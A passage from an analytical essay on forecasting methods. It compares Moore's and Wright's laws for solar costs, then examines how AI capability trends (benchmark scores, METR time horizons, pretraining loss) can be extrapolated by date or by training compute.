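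Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, then compared the two laws on 51 technologies, again fitting each to six years of data. They explicitly assumed that cumulative production was known in advance, so their forecasts from Wright's law were ex post, while those from Moore's law used only information available at the time. The assumption makes no difference one year ahead, because they counted experience with a lag, so next year's figure includes production only up to this year. At longer horizons, the Wright's law forecasts use production data from after the date the forecast was made.

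Even so, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate. The errors of the two laws usually had the same sign and a similar size. Wright's advantage appeared mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts.

Solar panels show how little the actual production figures were worth. Lafond and colleagues estimated that the log of the cost changed by μ = −0.121 a year, with yearly shocks of K = 0.153. For Wright's law they estimated ω = −0.380, which means that each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost by 23%. The remaining shocks, which production could not explain, had a standard deviation of 0.145. If the shocks are independent and the forecaster knows the coefficients, the typical errors ten years ahead are:

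| Forecast | Calculation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 0.153 × √10 | 0.48 |
| Wright's law, actual production | 0.145 × √10 | 0.46 |
| Wright's law, production extrapolated | √(0.145² + 0.380² × 0.133²) × √10 | 0.49 |

The last row adds the error from extrapolating cumulative production, whose yearly growth had a standard deviation of 0.133. Knowing ten years of future production exactly lowers the error by about 5%, but extrapolating it removes that gain. This calculation probably understates the value of knowing production, because production growth can stay high or low for several years in a row.

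The effect of adding production varied by technology. It reduced the unexplained yearly variation in the cost of titanium sponge, a raw form of the metal, by 24%. For laser diodes, it increased the unexplained variation by 12%, although their cumulative production had grown much more erratically.

### When production leaves its trend

Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts once production stops growing at its old rate. Nagy and colleagues could not test this case because their database contained too few technologies whose production had departed from exponential growth. In the solar estimates, the log of cumulative production grew by about 0.32 a year. If this growth halves, Moore's law still implies that the log of the cost will fall by 1.22 in ten years, which would bring the cost to 30% of its current level. Wright's law implies that the log will fall by 0.61, which would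 bring the cost to 54%.

If Wright's law is correct, a forecaster who keeps using Moore's law will be wrong by 0.61, which is more than the typical ten-year error of either method. Even an imprecise forecast of production can help, since one that anticipated half of the slowdown would halve this bias.

Because past trends were smooth, the laws are equally accurate, but it is also hard to tell which one is correct. A fall in cost can increase production, because cheaper products sell better, so a correlation between the two does not prove that production lowers costs. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Christopher Magee and others on fields in which costs had fallen exponentially, as Moore's law predicts, even though experience, measured by patents, had not grown exponentially.

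The Second World War came close to a natural experiment because battlefield needs, not prices, largely determined how many weapons the United States made. Production surged and then fell. Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, went into production in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September. Output dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of work per car continued to fall. This suggests that the current rate of production was not the main cause of the decline in hours. By itself, though, it does not separate the effect of experience from that of time, since both kept increasing.

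Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, combined 152 monthly records of labour productivity with cost data on more than 500 military products and a set of contract price indices. They attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and to progress that would have happened anyway, and reached the same conclusion in the published version (2022). The effect of experience varied greatly between products, so an even split is only a rough guide for any other technology.

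An even split would make both laws wrong after a slowdown. The table shows the cost of solar panels after ten years in which production grows at half its old rate, as a percentage of the starting cost:

| What lowers the cost | Actual cost | Moore's law | Wright's law, actual production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only production | 54% | 30% | 54% |
| Production and time equally | 40% | 30% | 54% |
| Only time | 30% | 30% | 54% |

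In the middle row, Moore's law is too optimistic by 0.30 in logs and Wright's law is too pessimistic by the same amount, so averaging the logs of the two forecasts gives the right answer. Production is a useful covariate here, but its coefficient should be half what it is in Wright's law, which is another case for shrinking a coefficient.

Growth in solar power will eventually slow. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if solar and wind power kept growing at current rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036. Moore's law predicts that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law predicts $12 to $15 under plausible deployment paths. Attributing the cost decline equally to time and production gives roughly $10 to $11.

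Baumgärtner and Farmer consider the difference between the two laws small compared with the uncertainty of the forecasts, and use Moore's law for simplicity. That is reasonable for a rough estimate, but the estimate is likely to be too low if growth in production slows. If production lowers costs at all, slower growth will leave the cost above the $8 that Moore's law implies. A forecaster can allow for that without knowing when growth will slow.

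## AI capabilities: forecasting by date or by computing power

Forecasters of AI capabilities face a choice much like the one between Moore's law and Wright's law. They can extrapolate test scores over time, which is a univariate forecast, or predict the scores from *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The second method has a covariate, so forecasting scores for 2030 also requires forecasting how much compute developers will use in 2030.

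### Six ways to forecast a benchmark score

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods of forecasting how well language models do on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. They started from either the release date or the logarithm of training compute, and from each they took three routes to the score:

- directly
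- through PC-1, the first principal component of a model's scores on many benchmarks, which is the weighted combination that best captures the differences between models
- through the model's Elo rating, which comes from people comparing the answers of two models and picking the better one

The two-step routes use an S-shaped curve to convert the intermediate measure into a score, because a score cannot exceed 100%. Suppose the best model gains 100 Elo points a year, and each 100 points raise the log-odds of solving a task by 1 (both numbers are invented). The score then rises from 50% to 73% after one year and to 88% after two, although the rating rises at a constant rate.

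The intermediate step also helps with new benchmarks, which often have results for only a few recent models. That history is too short to show a trend over time. Elo ratings go back further, so the forecaster can estimate the trend from them and use the benchmark results only to convert Elo ratings into benchmark scores.

Pimpale and colleagues backtested the methods on 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. For their forecasts, they chose to predict Elo from release date, then benchmark scores from Elo. This method is easier to apply because release dates are public, while the developers of leading models rarely publish their training compute. Leading models also usually have an Elo rating, even if nobody has run them on all the benchmarks that PC-1 requires.

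A backtest on that leaderboard can't measure the first advantage. The leaderboard covers models with publicly downloadable weights, whose developers often publish enough detail for others to calculate the compute. The compute-based methods therefore had better data in the backtest than they would have for the leading commercial models. A backtest that also supplies the compute of the models to be predicted is an ex post test.

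Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores for the beginning of 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems from open-source projects. They expected 54% for models in a simple, general-purpose setup and 87% for the best specialised systems. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025. The model scored about 74% in the minimal setup that the benchmark's maintainers use to compare models.

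The forecast for the best systems was therefore about 6 points too high, and the forecast for simple setups was about 20 points too low. In log-odds, the second error was about twice as large as the first. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because the forecasts left out recent gains from letting models compute for longer before answering. These are only two outcomes on one benchmark, so they don't show whether forecasting from compute would have been more accurate.

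### METR's time horizon

A benchmark is of little use for forecasting once models have nearly solved it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's *time horizon* as the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

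They used 170 tasks, mostly in software, which take people between one second and 30 hours. For most tasks, they timed professionals and averaged the successful attempts. They then fitted this curve to each model's successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and s determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the probability of success is 50%. The horizon for 80% success was typically four to six times shorter than h. If it is five times shorter, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete 80% of 24-minute tasks but only about 12% of 20-hour ones.

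GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues regressed the log of the horizon on the release date and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

Extrapolating from o3 to one-month tasks (167 working hours) takes log₂(167 × 60/110) = 6.5 doublings, or 3.7 years, which gives the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was later, mid-2029, partly because o3 was above the fitted line. With the 143-day doubling time they estimated from 2024 models, the same calculation gives late 2027.

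Kwa and colleagues' 80% interval for the date is only about two years wide. It covers the choice of tasks, models and statistical methods, but leaves out a future change in the trend and the difference between test tasks and real work, which they say account for most of their uncertainty.

The same proportional increase in the time horizon may also take more progress at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the log of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted while the best models were passing through the easy range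 would look too steep.

### What happens if compute grows more slowly

Training compute and AI time horizons have both grown exponentially, but compute may not continue to. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue that extrapolating time horizons by date would be too optimistic if compute growth slowed.

In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C and on an algorithmic multiplier A, which is how much better algorithms stretch each operation. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E:

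$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\theta}E^{\lambda}$$

A positive θ means that ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. The growth rate of A is then proportional to E^λ/A^θ. It is constant only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow at the same rate, so algorithms eventually grow λ/θ times as fast as experimental compute. If both kinds of compute grow at rate g, the growth rate of the horizon is

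$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\theta}\right)g$$

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Since the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant. Halving the growth of compute would then halve the growth of the horizon.

They could not establish this from the historical trends alone because, as with solar costs and cumulative production, any two exponential series have a stable ratio of growth rates, whether or not one causes the other. So they looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members used nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single slope for the log of the horizon against the log of compute explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families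 and benchmarks. Correcting for models that had used their compute inefficiently raised this to 95%. The estimated γ was about 0.45, so ten times the compute gives about 2.8 times the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this comparison decisive, because it rests on two families and they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. It also tests only half of the model, since it holds algorithms fixed and so provides no evidence that they would improve more slowly with less compute for experiments.

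They estimate that algorithmic progress multiplied the effect of training compute by about 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 37. With γ = 0.45 and the 207-day doubling time, this implies that compute and algorithms contributed about equally to the growth of the horizon. If algorithms kept improving at the same pace, halving the growth of compute would slow the horizon's growth by only about a quarter.

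In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues consider a middle case in which algorithmic progress depends on both researchers and compute. They estimate that if compute growth halves but staff numbers keep growing, horizon growth falls by about 45%. They also exclude a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems do the research and progress speeds up without more compute.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, as reported in September 2025. Under these projections, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI is then forecast to complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

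Later milestones are delayed more because the slowdown affects more of the time leading up to them. If growth halves on a given date, the time remaining until each milestone doubles, so a milestone that was one year away is delayed by one year, and one that was three years away is delayed by three.

The test on the two families also gave some evidence that returns to compute diminish. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. Their main results therefore depend heavily on the exact shape of a curve estimated from 30 data points.

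These are conditional forecasts, and Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative. So far there is little sign of a slowdown. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You, puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending was growing about threefold a year. This fits the projection, but the central claim remains untested because the projected slowdown begins only after 2028.

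### How progress departed from the trends

Time horizons have instead grown faster than the long-run trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary on METR's revised estimates, reports that the horizons of recent models doubled about every 3.5 months. That is roughly a tenfold increase each year, compared with about 3.3-fold under the long-run trend.

Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* describes a forecast that allowed for some of this and was still too low. In January 2026, the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth might have been faster, the forecaster, who now works at METR, chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

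In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Extrapolating from o3 at the original rate would have given about five hours. The forecaster no longer found it plausible that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and raised the guess for that month's time horizon to over 100 hours.

However, the estimate of 12 hours had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite contained only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR later estimated "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. So METR could no longer use the suite to tell whether 24 or 100 hours was the better forecast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,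 that capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

The faster growth is also hard to explain with the compute model. If time horizons grow in proportion to compute, they should double twice as fast only when compute grows twice as fast. Spending rises three- or fourfold a year, which doesn't suggest that compute growth has doubled, although spending is only a rough guide to the number of operations.

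One way to fix the model is to count a different kind of compute. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, an earlier forum post, argues that developers were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Growth would return to its old rate once this stage used about as much compute as the first, and the expansion would have brought the trend forward by less than a year. Results from early 2026 suggest that the effect was larger or lasted longer than that.

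Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested which kind of date trend would have forecast best. Epoch fitted eight curves to past results, used them to predict the following months' results, and repeated this as new models appeared. It used four measures, including METR's time horizon and its own Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. On three of them, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for models trained to reason at length before answering and one for all others. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the other. The fourth measure, from a benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

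The distinction between reasoning and other models is like the sprinkler irrigation dummy in the cranberry equation. It is easy to forecast once reasoning models exist, but someone extrapolating at the start of 2024 would have had to foresee them.

The date of the break may also differ between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that the ECI scores of OpenAI's best models began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. On this reading, the industry appeared to speed up a second time because Anthropic went through the same change later and then took the lead. If so, a forecaster should expect the second speed-up to end when every leading company has made the change, rather than predict a third.

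### The break in pretraining loss

The sharpest departure was in *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) published OpenAI's results since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these results, excluding OpenAI's internal model. On these lines, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

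At the new rate, the loss fell by 0.117 in nine months. At the old rate, it would have fallen by about 0.017 in that time, and a drop of 0.117 would have taken more than five years. A forecaster who extrapolated the loss from the end of 2025 would have missed most of that drop.

The exact figure may be unreliable. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI measured the loss on little text, and a change in how models split text into units may have affected the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was an artefact, although the blog's author doubts it. Cotra and Denain also chose the date of the break after seeing the data, so few models determine the slope of the second line.

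gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research, with plenty of unused compute available. If this is right, the old trend was unusually flat and the new one may not last. Someone inside OpenAI who knew its plans for pretraining runs could have forecast both periods better than the calendar did. An outsider would have had to forecast when OpenAI would fix its problems.

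Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note on why the loss departed from its trend when the ECI and METR's own index, the MCI, did not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which the loss does not measure. Whether a date trend failed in 2026 therefore depends partly on which measure is being forecast.

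The choice of target, a test score or useful work, may matter even more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from ECI scores with the lengths of tasks that models completed inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because the comparison mixes different tasks and ways of counting time. But with gaps this large, an accurate benchmark forecast could still be a very poor forecast of how much research a model can do.

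### Errors in past compute

To forecast AI capabilities by compute instead of date, a forecaster needs to know how much compute past models used. Developers usually keep this secret, so outsiders estimate it from spending, chips and other clues. Whitfill and colleagues, for example, estimated the number of operations from OpenAI's spending, and they acknowledge some guesswork about which chips OpenAI used, how heavily and at what price.

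In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computing power used for Anthropic's models had typically been too high, and that most of the Claude models released that year, including some of the most capable of their time, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply to that post points out that the claim covers only "most" of the models, so the largest may have used more.

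Outsiders can struggle to tell whether compute caused a jump in capability, even after it happens. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above the trend. Anthropic credited human research but withheld the details, while others suspected a larger training run.

The effect of such errors depends on their pattern. If every estimate is three times the true value, the log of compute is too high by the same amount for every model. The fitted intercept offsets this, so the forecasts don't change.

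An exaggeration that grows over time is worse. Suppose a capability score rises by 10 points a year, and outsiders think compute quadruples each year when it only doubles. They will credit each doubling with 5 points instead of 10. If they also expect compute to quadruple next year, they will correctly forecast a rise of 10 points, because the two mistakes cancel. But a regulator who uses their equation to predict the effect of a true quadrupling will get 10 points instead of 20.

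Even 20 would be too high if better algorithms caused part of the past rise. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as attributing much of the recent progress to algorithms. A forecaster who uses compute as the only covariate attributes all of that progress to compute.

Random errors in the compute estimates flatten the regression slope. If the errors in log compute are unrelated to true log compute and have the same variance across the models, the slope will be about half its true value. That smaller slope is appropriate for an outsider whose compute estimate for the next model will be just as noisy. Anthropic, which knows how much compute its next model will use, would need the true slope.
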